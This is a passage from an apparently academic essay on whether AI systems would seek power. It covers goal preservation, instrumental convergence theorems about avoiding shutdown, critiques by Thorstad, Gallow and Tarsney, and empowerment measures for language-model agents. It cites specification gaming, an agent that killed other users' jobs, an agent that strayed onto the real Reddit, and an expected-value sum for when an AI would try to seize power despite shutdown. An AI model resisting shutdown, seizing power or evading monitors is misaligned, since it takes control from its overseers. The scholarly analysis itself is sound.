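Orthogonalists can reply that they already accept that AI systems with different goals would gather resources. If an AI has lost interest in sand but still gathers resources, it may have acquired some other goal that the resources serve, as Bostrom would expect. For Le and Land to be right, something must have made the AI want resources for their own sake. The usefulness of resources does not explain this change, because they would be equally useful to an AI that wanted them only as a means. And if some process can turn resources into a final goal, there is no obvious reason why a similar process could not do the same for sand or human welfare.

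It also wouldn't matter much if every motive were, at bottom, a drive toward self-preservation and growth. An AI might regard making sure the sand got counted as part of continuing to be itself. It would then behave just like an AI that had counting as a final goal.

The argument from rewriting also assumes that an AI would let its goal change. Le thinks Bostrom is far too quick to suppose that a superintelligence would always keep the task people gave it. He has a point, since the orthogonality thesis covers which goals can go with which levels of intelligence, not how long a goal will last. Bostrom argues separately that goals will last.

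### Whether an agent would keep its goals

An AI that wants paperclips will make fewer of them if it stops wanting them. It judges any change to its goal by the goal it has now, so it has a reason to refuse. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) accordingly says that an instrumentally rational paperclip maximiser will, by default, want to stop anyone from tampering with its final goals. The AI has the same reason to refuse to replace paperclips with power as its final goal. It may want a great deal of power, but it would see that an AI that wanted nothing else might never make any paperclips.

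In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to study agents with randomly chosen desires. Gallow finds that instrumental rationality still biases them toward choices that preserve their desires. This supports Bostrom, although a bias doesn't guarantee that the agents will make those choices.

There are exceptions, in which an agent's present goal gives it a reason to change that goal. *AGI Safety Literature Review* gives the example of an agent that changes its goals to always honour contracts, because other agents will then be more willing to make deals with it. An AI might also give up its goal of making paperclips if people were going to switch off every paperclip maximiser they found. An AI could conceivably adopt power as a final goal for a similar reason, perhaps to frighten its rivals, but that would depend on its situation and would not follow from its being intelligent.

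Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires agents to keep their goals. They distinguish means-rationality (taking suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing ends for good reasons). Predictions about superintelligence usually assume only means-rationality, because the AI's ends could be anything. The three argue that an agent can abandon a goal without ever failing to take a required means to a goal it has. Before the change, the agent has not yet failed to achieve the goal, and afterwards it no longer has the goal, so it does not need the means.

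A LessWrong discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* includes the example of Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever somebody offers her some. On Monday night she decides to abandon this goal, and on Tuesday she declines cake from a friend. She has not failed by her own standards, because she no longer has that goal.

A critic in the same discussion replies with the case of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job will take two days, and she will lose her goal before the second day unless she presses a button on the first. She knows this and doesn't press it. The critic agrees that Marian does nothing irrational on the second day, when she no longer cares about the wall, but argues that she makes a mistake on the first, when she decides not to press the button. She still wants a blue wall then, and she can see that she won't get one unless she goes on wanting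 it.

Southan et al. anticipated this kind of objection. They accept that it is normally irrational for an agent to ensure that it will later lack the means to its goal. They could say, for example, that Marian would be irrational to throw away her brushes on the first day. They make an exception when the means the agent gives up is the goal itself, because the agent is then not left with an unachieved goal. The critic answers that irrationality consists in not taking the necessary means, whether or not a goal later goes unachieved.

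The critic seems right about Marian, but less clearly right about Ronya. Some desires matter only for as long as people have them. Someone who is hungry wants lunch, but has no reason to make sure they are still hungry at three o'clock. Ronya's interest in cake could be like this, in which case she loses nothing by giving it up. Marian, however, wants the wall to be blue, and it will not be blue if she stops caring. Southan concedes in the discussion that cake is not the best case.

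A commenter expresses the difference with two formulas. Let s*ₜ* be the state of the world at time *t*, V₀ the values that an agent has now, and V*ₜ* the values that it will have at time *t*. The agent could try to maximise either of these expected totals:

- E[Σ*ₜ* V₀(s*ₜ*)], which scores every future state by the agent's present values
- E[Σ*ₜ* V*ₜ*(s*ₜ*)], which scores each state by the values the agent will have at the time

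Suppose an AI can either make ten paperclips a day for two days, or make ten paperclips today, switch its goal to cakes overnight, and make ten cakes tomorrow. The first formula scores keeping the goal at 20 and switching at 10, so the AI keeps its goal. The second scores both plans at 20, so the AI has no reason to prefer either.

Southan says that the argument does not rely on any particular formula, and that an agent could take its present goal into account but regard the goal's failure as irrelevant to a future in which the agent no longer has that goal. Southan accepts that keeping a goal is usually useful for achieving it, and does not predict that AI systems will abandon their goals, only that instrumental rationality does not forbid them to. The commenter thinks that developers will probably build AI systems of the first kind anyway, because people are roughly like that and current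 systems seem to be too. Southan finds this plausible, but points out that it depends on what particular AI systems are like, whereas Bostrom's argument was supposed to cover any superintelligence.

Even if the timing problem is real, it would remove one reason for expecting an AI to keep its goals but would not give the AI a reason to choose power instead. As the commenter notes, an AI of the second kind would do best to adopt a goal very easy to achieve. It might come to want the world to be exactly as it already is, and then it would have no use for more power. An AI that did pursue power for its own sake would be equally free to stop. To rule that out, Le would need to show that an agent cannot stop aiming at power and remain an agent, which does not follow from the fact that all goals require means.

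## Power as a useful means: instrumental convergence and its theorems

Most researchers who expect AI systems to seek power start, like Le, from the fact that goals require means, but they conclude only that AI systems will want power as a means. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that almost all advanced systems would protect their goals from change, and would also tend to protect themselves from harm and acquire resources. Four years later, Bostrom developed the idea as "instrumental convergence". He argues that some things would improve an agent's chances of reaching its final goal across a very wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He lists survival, keeping one's final goals, better thinking, better technology, and resources. If Anyone Builds It's *Instrumental Convergence*, a web page that accompanies a book about superintelligence,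 compares AI systems to drivers, who have many different destinations but nearly all need to stop for fuel.

Christian Tarsney suggests in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that many if not all of the items on Bostrom's list are forms of power, though the list does not include power itself. More money or information, for example, puts an agent in a better position to achieve its goals.

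Omohundro called these tendencies drives, a word that Bostrom finds misleading because it suggests an inner pull that willpower can sometimes resist. People file tax returns to avoid trouble that would interfere with many of their other goals, but nobody would normally say they have a drive to do so. Katsafanas's drives fit the word better, since they lead people to seek new objects, whereas people usually stop once they have filed a tax return.

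Bostrom does not think that agents will pursue these things in every situation. A young sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its brain, which it no longer needs. An agent with reliable advisers might likewise have little use for more intelligence of its own.

He thinks resources are a stronger case, because a superintelligence with advanced technology could collect them with very little effort. An AI that wanted only to make 32 paperclips could, once it had made them, use more resources to check and recheck the count. Each check would be less useful than the one before, but if collecting the resources took no effort and the AI had nothing better to do, it would have no reason to stop. An agent without such technology, or one with strong competitors, might find that expansion was not worth the effort.

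### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that are easy to run together:

1. Goal Realization: there are things, such as power, that would raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of goals and situations.
2. Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue these things.
3. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that their success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

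Bostrom asserts Goal Realization, the claim that some things, such as resources, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. From this he infers Goal Pursuit, the claim that a wide range of agents are likely to pursue those things. Thorstad objects that the inference fails because agents have several goals at once. Money would help Thorstad with many things, but he would not rob a bank even if he were certain to escape, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Gallow also rejects the inference, but without appealing to scruples. Being a billionaire might well help Gallow, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because trying would take too much time and would probably fail.

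Some people reply that gaining power would have much smaller drawbacks for a superintelligence than for a human. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent does not want, so people who say this are already making assumptions about what the AI wants. This answer is only partly convincing. If better technology lets an AI gather resources with less time and energy, the drawbacks shrink for every agent that has other uses for its time and energy, and there must be a great many such agents. But they do not shrink for an agent that dislikes taking things from people.

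An agent that pursues power may still stop well short of catastrophe. Thorstad notes that most people want some money, far fewer would rob a bank, and very few want to rule the world. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems with nation states, which can seek power without destroying every competitor because they may also give some weight to the welfare of people in other countries. The best-known argument for catastrophe, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, depends on the strongest of the three claims.

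Defenders of that claim often answer that AI systems may not have the scruples that restrain people, because training can give them goals their developers never intended. Thorstad describes an agent whose developers rewarded it for having few visibly dry tomatoes. It learned to put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. Another agent learned to open chests with keys, but when it was in a place full of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad accepts that such errors will continue but thinks they would have to be far worse to support Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. For example, an AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless.

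Thorstad also argues that language models understand what people mean much better than these simple systems did. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give every living person tumours to find a cure for cancer sooner, it answered that it would not and explained why. This is weak evidence about what AI agents will do, because the agent that ended two other users' training jobs to free memory for its own task might also have given the right answer if asked about such a case beforehand. Still, ending six processes is very far from disempowering humanity, and Thorstad is right that the step from one to the other needs an argument.

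### A theorem about keeping options open

Several researchers have tried to replace the informal argument with a proof. Most of the later theorems build on results that Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*.

They represent the world as a Markov decision process, a standard model in machine learning. It has a finite number of states. In each state the agent chooses an action, which takes it to another state or leaves it where it is, and chance sometimes affects the result. A reward function R gives every state a number for how well it serves the agent's goal, and the agent collects the reward of each state it visits.

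Later rewards count for less, because the agent multiplies a reward *t* steps ahead by γ*ᵗ*, where the discount rate γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps ahead is worth about 0.35 now. A policy is a rule that determines what the agent does in each state, and a policy is optimal if no other has a higher expected total of discounted rewards. V*(s) is that expected total for an agent that starts in state s and follows an optimal policy.

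Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure it, they draw reward functions at random from some distribution and work out how well an optimal agent would do, on average, from a given state:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)]

E is the average over the reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent gets this reward for being in state s, whatever it does next. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns a total into something like an average per step. If every state had a reward of 0.7, V*(s) would be 0.7/(1 − γ), which grows without limit as γ approaches 1, but POWER would be 0.7 for every γ. Turner and colleagues prefer this measure to empowerment, which measures how much information an agent's actions can carry into the states it later observes.

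A simple case shows how POWER depends on options. Suppose that an agent in state s has to move to one of *n* end states and then stay there for ever, and that the rewards are independent random numbers, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. An optimal agent goes to the end state with the highest reward. If M is that reward, the agent receives M at every later step:

V*(s) = R(s) + γM + γ²M + … = R(s) + γM/(1 − γ)

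Subtracting R(s) and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ leaves M. So POWER here is the average value of M, which is the largest of *n* random numbers. M is below some number x only if all *n* rewards are below x, and the probability of that is x*ⁿ*. The probability density of M is therefore *n*x*ⁿ*⁻¹, and its average is

∫₀¹ x · *n*x*ⁿ*⁻¹ dx = *n*/(*n* + 1)

POWER is 1/2 with one end state, 2/3 with two, and 8/9 with eight. Each additional end state adds less than the one before. The second raises POWER by 1/6, and the ninth raises it by 1/90.

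### What "most" means

These figures depend on the assumption that rewards are uniform and independent. A different distribution could reverse the ranking of states. For example, if it were certain that the agent wanted only to be switched off, no state would have more POWER than the off state.

To get a result that does not depend on one distribution, Turner and colleagues shuffle a reward function's numbers among the states in every possible way and count how many of the resulting arrangements favour one action over another. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates the count with Pac-Man. The player can run into a ghost and die, or escape and end up with either a cherry or an apple. Any three different rewards, such as 10, 5 and 0, can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways. Two of the six give the highest reward to death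 and four give it to a piece of fruit, so escaping is best in four cases out of six.

The theorem generalises this example. Suppose that relabelling some states would turn the options an agent has after action *b* into some of the options it has after action *a*. Suppose also that the agent can reach the states in question only by taking one of these two actions. Then, for any reward function, at least as many arrangements of its rewards among the states make *a* optimal as make *b* optimal. The same holds for distributions over reward functions, and a companion result holds for POWER.

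The proof starts with any arrangement of rewards that makes *b* better than *a*. Swapping the rewards of the states beyond *b* with those of their copies beyond *a* produces an arrangement that makes *a* better than *b*. Each arrangement that favours *b* therefore has a partner of its own that favours *a*, so those that favour *b* can never be in the majority.

Turner and colleagues apply a related theorem to shutdown, which they represent as a state the agent can never leave. The theorem covers agents that maximize their average reward over the long run. If such an agent could settle in shutdown or any of eight other states, and all nine had different rewards, shutdown would have the highest reward in only one-ninth of the ways to assign those rewards to the states. The agent would avoid shutdown in the rest.

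An optimal agent does not always move toward greater POWER. In one example from Turner and colleagues, with uniformly distributed rewards, an agent can go to a state whose POWER is 3/4 or to one whose POWER is 2/3, and the state with less POWER is the better choice with probability 2/3. The state with more POWER leaves three endings open, but going there is a detour if the agent wants one of the two endings it can reach from the other state. They include the example to show that their theorem is not a tautology.

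The theorem applies to agents that act optimally in finite worlds they can observe completely. Turner and Tadepalli drop the requirement of optimality and show that a similar tendency holds for any decision-maker that is "retargetable", roughly meaning that changing its settings can redirect it from a smaller set of outcomes to a larger one. Turner and colleagues say that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

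### Thorstad's objections to the theorem

Thorstad's first complaint is that the theorem supports the wrong premise. People fear that an AI will gain resource control, meaning command over the things and people that matter to humanity. The theorem is about keeping options open, and its clearest application is to shutdown. Thorstad thinks resistance to shutdown matters mainly later in the argument, as a reply to the objection that people could switch off an AI that was trying to take over. Such resistance does not show that an AI would try to take over.

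Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". But POWER only measures how well placed an agent is to achieve goals, and an agent could seek it to benefit humanity or save the whales. It is also not obvious that disempowering people would preserve an AI's options. Thorstad cites Gallow's suggestion that it might remove some by leaving the AI with fewer agents to interact with.

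I think this objection succeeds against the conjecture but understates the importance of the result about shutdown, which does not assume that the agent already has a dangerous goal. If an AI with a harmless goal resists being switched off, its interests conflict with those of the people who want to switch it off, and it has some reason to gain control over them. The theorem does not establish how much control it would need, which depends on how determined they are and what else it could do, such as hide or persuade them.

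Thorstad uses the example of Dreamland to challenge the counting of reward arrangements. In the example, designers replace the off state with a large network of states in which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely among these states but can never leave the network. If there are eight ordinary end states and 92 states in Dreamland, the highest reward falls in Dreamland in 92% of arrangements. By the reasoning that led to the conclusion about shutdown, most agents would go to Dreamland and stay there.

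If that is right, designers can easily make AI systems safe by telling them about Dreamland. If it is wrong, that is presumably because a sensible agent would see that counting one sheep is much like counting another, and would care about Dreamland no more than about a single off state. Thorstad has considerable sympathy with this second answer. But it implies that the number of states an agent can reach is a poor predictor of where it will go, and the prediction about shutdown relied on that number.

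A defender of the theorem could reply that the states an agent can reach by staying on differ in ways that matter to most goals people would give it. A system built to make paperclips, drive cars or prove theorems can't do its job while it is off or counting sheep. This seems to me a good reason to expect such systems to avoid both. But it relies on the goals that AI systems are likely to have, whereas the theorem relies on counting every possible arrangement of rewards.

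Thorstad's remaining objection is that an agent acts on the goals it has, and shuffled versions of those goals may have no bearing on what it does. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers produces a person who would rather rob her. If blackmail and murder are added to the options, most ways of assigning the values rank a crime highest. But this does not make the person more likely to commit one, or show that they were lucky to turn out kind, because they did not acquire their values at random during their upbringing. Thorstad thinks the same could be true of an AI that learned its values from reasonably good training.

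Turner and colleagues anticipate part of this, noting that their count gives every arrangement equal weight, although some may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They answer that designers may find it hard to specify one that does not encourage bad power-seeking.

That may be true, but counting goals does not establish it. When developers fail to give an AI the goal they intended, the result will probably be closer to that goal than a random one would be. For example, an AI meant to open chests might learn to collect keys instead. Whether such near misses usually favour seeking power depends on how training works. A small error is not always safe, since the agent that wants keys might resist being switched off so that it can collect more.

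### What random desires would lead to

Gallow supposes, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligent agent called Sia has random desires, drawn from a distribution that favours no outcome over any other. In a single decision, with no further choices to come, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts, even if one is seizing resources and the other is leaving them alone.

When there are three or more acts, some can still be likelier than others to come out on top. If Sia's desires are normally distributed, the likelihood depends on the quantity

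‖P_A‖ = √(Σ P_A(W)²)

where P_A(W) is the probability that act A would lead to outcome W. For an act with a certain outcome this is 1, and for a toss of a fair coin between two outcomes it is about 0.71. Sia is likelier to choose acts for which it is high, which are those that leave less to chance.

The reason is that an act with a certain outcome is exactly as good as that outcome, which Sia may love or hate. The value of a coin toss is the average of two outcomes, and averages tend to be less extreme. The certain act is therefore more often the best option, and also more often the worst. The effect can be modest, as in Gallow's illustration with three acts, where the probabilities are about 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

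This bias does not clearly favour power. Gallow points out that Sia will not know in advance what a more intelligent version of itself would choose, so enhancing its own mind may leave more to chance. Protecting the life of a new and disruptive agent may also leave more to chance.

Besides this bias and the one toward preserving desires, Gallow finds a third, toward acts that allow more choices later. This agrees with the theorem of Turner and colleagues. If many plans begin with one act and few with another, a plan chosen at random as the agent's favourite is more likely to begin with the first act. But having more choices is not the same as having power in the ordinary sense, and it can be a burden, since more options take longer to compare and neighbours with fewer options may resent the agent.

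Gallow also allows Sia to have preferences about more than final outcomes. If Sia wants to calculate digits of π, it may prefer not to pause its calculations to turn humanity's atoms into something useful. A model in which Sia cares only about final outcomes would rule out this preference by assumption. Gallow concludes that the three biases support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe only weakly, if at all.

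### Why options cannot always be ranked by power

Tarsney, replying to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's argument, thinks there is more truth in instrumental convergence than they allow. Tarsney describes an agent's position by the lotteries (assignments of probabilities to outcomes) it could bring about from there. One position gives an agent more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and some others. An agent with random desires is then more likely to choose the more powerful position than the less powerful one. If the larger set of lotteries extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent will choose the more powerful position with probability 1.

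Gallow objects that results of this kind are too easy to obtain. If power means being able to pursue one's ends effectively without giving anything up, then of course it is useful, but free birthday candles are useful in that sense too, and nobody predicts that superintelligent machines will collect them. Tarsney replies that the results also show that agents may give something up or take a risk to gain power. The results also cover some of Bostrom's examples, such as survival. A destroyed agent can bring about only one lottery, and a surviving agent could usually bring about roughly the same one by doing nothing, so survival almost always offers at least as much power as destruction.

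Most actions close some possibilities and open others. Comparing the resulting positions would be easier with a measure of power that ranked every pair of them and predicted which one a random agent was more likely to choose. Tarsney proves that no such measure exists unless we know more about how the agent's desires arise.

The proof uses a choice between two kinds of control. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position the agent can strike out any outcome it likes, and chance then decides equally among the other nine. In the other it can favour any outcome it likes, which then has a probability of 1/4, while each of the others has a probability of 1/12. An agent that is easy to please gives nine outcomes a value of 1 and the remaining one a value of 0. An agent that is hard to please gives one outcome a value of 1 and the other nine a value of 0. Their expected values are as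 follows:

| | Strike out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1 | 11/12 |
| Hard to please | 1/9 | 1/4 |

The agent that is easy to please wants to avoid the one bad outcome, so it prefers the position that lets it rule that outcome out. The other agent prefers the position that makes its one good outcome more likely. Neither position gives more power in a sense that would predict both agents' behaviour.

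The difficulty matters less as an agent comes closer to absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent that maximises expected value could not be in a better position than that, whatever it wants. So if a future AI has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, we can predict that it will be tempted to try, even if we don't know its goals, unless its prospects are already very good or it would have to give up a lot in the attempt. Instrumental convergence may be much less useful for predicting what any one agent will do in a world where many powerful agents keep one another in check.

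Tarsney adds that one person can gain power without others losing any. If friends are ordering a pizza and each will go along with whatever anyone suggests, each has absolute power over the toppings. Conflict arises when agents want different things and will not give way.

Tarsney also thinks that the exact probabilities may not matter much to someone worried about catastrophe, since an even chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is alarming enough. This is a fair reply to anyone reassured by how small Gallow's biases are. But an agent could prefer more power to less without disempowering humanity, so the chance of disempowerment may be lower than even, and Tarsney does not claim otherwise.

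### Power as far as it serves a goal

Everyone in this debate treats power as an instrumental goal. How much an agent wants power therefore depends on its final goal, and an agent that knows its goal may have no use for many of its options. POWER is an average over many possible goals. Going from two end states to eight raises this average from 2/3 to 8/9, but in a quarter of cases the best of the eight is one of the original two, so the other six are worth nothing to the agent. Gallow imagines that Sia wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or inventing new technology would delay the delivery.

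Whether an AI has reason to seek power also depends on its chance of success and on what the attempt uses up. Suppose an AI values its present prospects at 0.6 and its prospects with much more power at 0.9. If it tries to gain this power and fails, people will switch it off, which it values at 0. The attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of success is greater than 0.6/0.9, or about 67 per cent. If the attempt also uses up time and materials worth 0.1, whether or not it succeeds, the chance has to be greater than about 78 per cent. If more power would not help the AI achieve its goal, its prospects would still be worth 0.6 after succeeding, and it would have no reason to try even if success were certain.

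## Empowerment: power measured as control over future states

A sand-counting AI would want power only as far as it helped with the counting. An engineer who tried to build a machine that wanted only power would need a measure of power that did not depend on other goals. POWER does not meet this need, because it is an average over many goals. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, proposed a measure that does not refer to goals.

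Animals and people often seek things that widen their options. A bacterium surrounded by sugar lives longer and can reach more places, a high-ranking chimpanzee has more choice of mates, and money in the bank gives a person more opportunities. Players of the board game Othello improved their strategy when they realised how much it helps to have many moves available.

Klyubin and colleagues measure how much an agent's actions can change what it later observes, using mathematics from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. Counting the available actions would be misleading, since several actions may have the same result. A prisoner in a locked cell can pace, jump or shout and will still be in the cell.

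### Bits and channel capacity

Information is measured in bits. Learning the result of a fair coin toss gives someone 1 bit, because it settles which of two equally likely outcomes occurred. Learning which of eight equally likely outcomes occurred gives 3 bits, because three yes-or-no questions, each halving the possibilities, are enough to identify it. For N equally likely outcomes, the amount is log₂ N bits.

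If some possibilities are likelier than others, there is less to find out on average. Entropy, written H, covers both cases:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, because its result is easier to predict.

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose someone signals from a distant hill with a red or a green lamp. On a clear night, an observer can be certain which lamp was used, but in fog some doubt remains. The capacity of a channel is the highest mutual information the sender could achieve by choosing how often to use each signal.

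Klyubin and colleagues treat an agent as both the sender and the receiver. It sends signals by acting and receives them through its sensors. Its empowerment is the capacity of this channel:

𝔈 = max I(A*ⁿ*; S*ₜ₊ₙ*)

Here A*ⁿ* is a sequence of *n* actions that starts at time *t*, S*ₜ₊ₙ* is what the agent's sensors register at the end, and I is the mutual information between them, which equals H(S*ₜ₊ₙ*) − H(S*ₜ₊ₙ* | A*ⁿ*). The maximum is over all ways of assigning probabilities to the action sequences.

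Suppose an agent has eight buttons, each of which reliably takes it to a different room. Once we know which button it pressed, we know which room it is in, so the second term is 0. The first term is greatest when the agent is equally likely to press any button. It is then log₂ 8, so the agent's empowerment is 3 bits. *Empowerment*, a later introduction by Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), shows that whenever each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach.

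Now suppose there are only two buttons and two rooms, and each button takes the agent to the wrong room 10% of the time. If the agent presses the buttons equally often, the uncertainty about the room is 1 bit. Once we know which button it pressed, the remaining uncertainty is 0.47 bits, the same as for the biased coin. Empowerment is therefore 1 − 0.47, or about 0.53 bits. If each button took the agent to the wrong room half the time, empowerment would be 0, because the choice of button would make no difference.

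An agent whose actions change nothing that it observes also has 0 bits of empowerment. Its buttons might be disconnected, or they might work but lead to rooms that look identical to it. Klyubin and colleagues mention a neurosurgeon who sees that a patient can make a particular neuron fire. If the patient never perceives any effect of this, the ability adds nothing to the patient's empowerment. An agent that could black out a distant city but never observe the result would also gain no empowerment from that ability, though people in the city would consider it powerful.

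Empowerment measures what an agent could do, regardless of what it actually does. An agent with eight working buttons has 3 bits of empowerment even if it always presses the same one. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) therefore treats the maximum in the definition as a way to score a state rather than a prediction of behaviour. It also uses a version of the measure in which the agent can react to what it sees along the way, whereas the original fixes the whole sequence of actions in advance. This version never gives a lower figure, and it may give a higher one because reacting can help the agent reach an outcome more reliably.

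### What empowerment-maximising agents do

To use empowerment to choose its actions, an agent needs to predict their results. It can then work out how much empowerment it would have after each available action and choose the one that leads to the most.

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv ran an early test in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, using a maze of 10 by 10 squares. On each turn the agent could move to an adjacent square or stay where it was. Over five steps, its empowerment ranged from 3.46 bits in the worst squares, from which it could reach 11 squares, to 5.52 bits in the best, from which it could reach 46. An agent that moves to increase its empowerment leaves dead ends for better-connected parts of the maze. It stops once no neighbouring square offers more, because this rule gives it no reason to use the options it has gained.

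In another test, the world was an open grid with a box in the middle. If the agent could see and push the box, empowerment was highest near it, because there the agent could choose the box's position as well as its own. If the box could not be moved, it was an obstacle, and empowerment was lower around it. If the agent could push the box but not see it, the box did not affect empowerment.

Salge and colleagues describe using empowerment to control a simulated pendulum with a motor. Nobody programmed the controller to balance the pendulum, but it swung the pendulum up and held it upright. Other researchers have applied the method to a simulated bicycle.

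With a more powerful motor, however, the pendulum could come to rest at the bottom, because the motor could move it anywhere from there without first getting it into a better position. Similarly, if the agent in the maze looks 100 steps ahead, it can reach all 100 squares from anywhere. Every square then gives it log₂ 100, or about 6.6, bits of empowerment, so it has no reason to move. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods".

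So an agent that wants only empowerment may run out of reasons to do anything, though it could still find more to do if it could alter itself. Klyubin and colleagues point out that an agent can gain empowerment by improving its sensors, to tell more outcomes apart, or its actuators (the parts it acts with), to produce more of them.

An agent that seeks empowerment would also try to avoid destruction, even if nobody separately programmed it to. Salge and colleagues note that, for such an agent, having no empowerment is equivalent to death.

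When several agents each maximise their own empowerment, whether they gain at one another's expense depends on the world they share. In some of the simulations that Salge and colleagues review, one agent could gain only if another lost, while in others selfish agents all ended up with high empowerment. One group of agents could sense only how crowded their surroundings were. They needed neighbours to have anything to observe, but too many left them unable to move, so they formed elaborate patterns. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) cautions that the formula for a single agent does not extend directly to several interacting ones.

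### A motive that needs no reward

Engineers usually have to design a new reward for a learning agent whenever its task changes. Klyubin and colleagues wanted to avoid this. Empowerment depends only on the agent's sensors, its actuators and the part of the world within its reach, so the same formula can guide a pendulum or a robot in a maze. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) presents empowerment as a step towards more complex behaviour.

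The other reason was biological. An animal cannot learn from a mistake that kills it, so evolution may have given animals a general preference for being prepared. Salge and colleagues observe that most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even when they have no bottle to open. They hypothesise that organisms without a specific goal behave as if they were maximising empowerment, but say the evidence so far is inconclusive.

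The motive has a drawback for engineers because the machine will not go to a state that offers few options, even when people want it to. A robot that should fetch a cup from a narrow cupboard might stay in the middle of the kitchen instead.

The pendulum's controller seeks empowerment as a final goal, since it has no other goal that empowerment would serve. Such programs therefore show that intrinsic power-seeking is possible, at least in the engineers' loose sense of "seeking". They do not show that agency requires it, since the controller has this goal only because somebody chose it. If the programmer made the agent in the maze take whichever action led to the least empowerment, it would head for a dead end but would still be just as much an agent.

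Every agent with sensors and actuators has some amount of empowerment, possibly zero, just as every object has a temperature. It does not follow that every agent wants more of it. If the hypothesis about organisms is true, evolution, rather than an engineer, would have produced their taste for options, because options helped them survive and reproduce. This fits Land's account of how means become ends. A creature with a different evolutionary history might lack the taste.

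### Estimates for language-model agents

An agent that browses the web has far too many possible actions and pages for anyone to calculate its empowerment directly. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) estimates a related quantity, effective empowerment, which is the mutual information between the actions an agent actually takes and the states that follow. Unlike empowerment, it is not maximized over all the ways the agent could act. The agent that always presses the same one of its eight buttons has 3 bits of empowerment but 0 bits of effective empowerment.

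Their method uses neural networks to estimate, from records of an agent's behaviour, how much knowing its action helps predict its later observations. They checked the estimates on two puzzles against the true values, which they could calculate, and found rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.94.

Agents with more effective empowerment generally did better at their tasks. When Song and colleagues removed the instruction to reason before acting, effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in a grid puzzle and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. On realistic websites, effective empowerment rose with performance in three of four kinds of task. The exception was shopping, where Song and colleagues suspect that agents could navigate the site but failed because they reasoned badly about prices.

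Some agents got high empowerment scores without doing their tasks well. One model left the test site for outside websites, mostly the real Reddit, in about 40% of its attempts at the Reddit tasks. This raised its score, but it failed those attempts. In a simulated customer-service job, the smaller models made up invalid commands and got back a variety of error messages, which the method counted as influence.

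Song and colleagues also tested whether the measure could detect when an agent gains access to more of its environment. They changed a shopping site so that the agent had to find a username and password and log in before it could do its work. GPT-4o managed this in 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid login details averaged 0.268 bits, compared with −0.094 bits for invalid ones. (The estimates can be negative even though true mutual information cannot.) A monitor could use such jumps to flag important actions without needing a predefined list.

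The score does not measure how much an agent wants power. Song and colleagues say that a highly empowered agent need not be power-seeking. GPT-4o, for example, needed the password for its assigned work. An agent could also want power and get a low score. If it tried to get an administrator's password every time it was in a certain situation, anyone who knew the situation could predict the action. The action would then add no information about what followed, and its score would be 0.

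### AI that maximises human empowerment

Several researchers have proposed that an AI should maximise people's empowerment instead of its own. The AI could then help people without working out what they want, because it would try to leave them able to do many different things.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies this to an assistant that suggests code. Programmers spend part of their time typing predictable lines, which carry little information about what the finished program will do. The assistant learns to write these lines and stop where the programmer has a decision to make. In a study with 18 people, 78% preferred it to an assistant without this training. Participants accepted about 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% for the other assistant, and deleted less of what they had accepted.

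Predictability is only a rough guide to empowerment. A predictable keystroke cannot carry much information about the future, but an unpredictable one, such as a programmer's choice of variable name, may also have little effect on what happens later. Ellis and colleagues also warn that an assistant trained to empower itself would be "a general power-seeking agent".

An assistant that empowers one person may reduce someone else's power. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) describes simulations of a user, a bystander and an assistant on a 5-by-5 grid. The user and the bystander each tried to reach their own goals, and boxes could block their way. Some assistants learned to maximise the user's effective empowerment, while others tried to infer the user's goal and help with it. The paper compares the bystander's effective empowerment with what it would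 have been if the assistant had acted at random. For each level of ability, the table gives the share of 100 random layouts in which the bystander was worse off.

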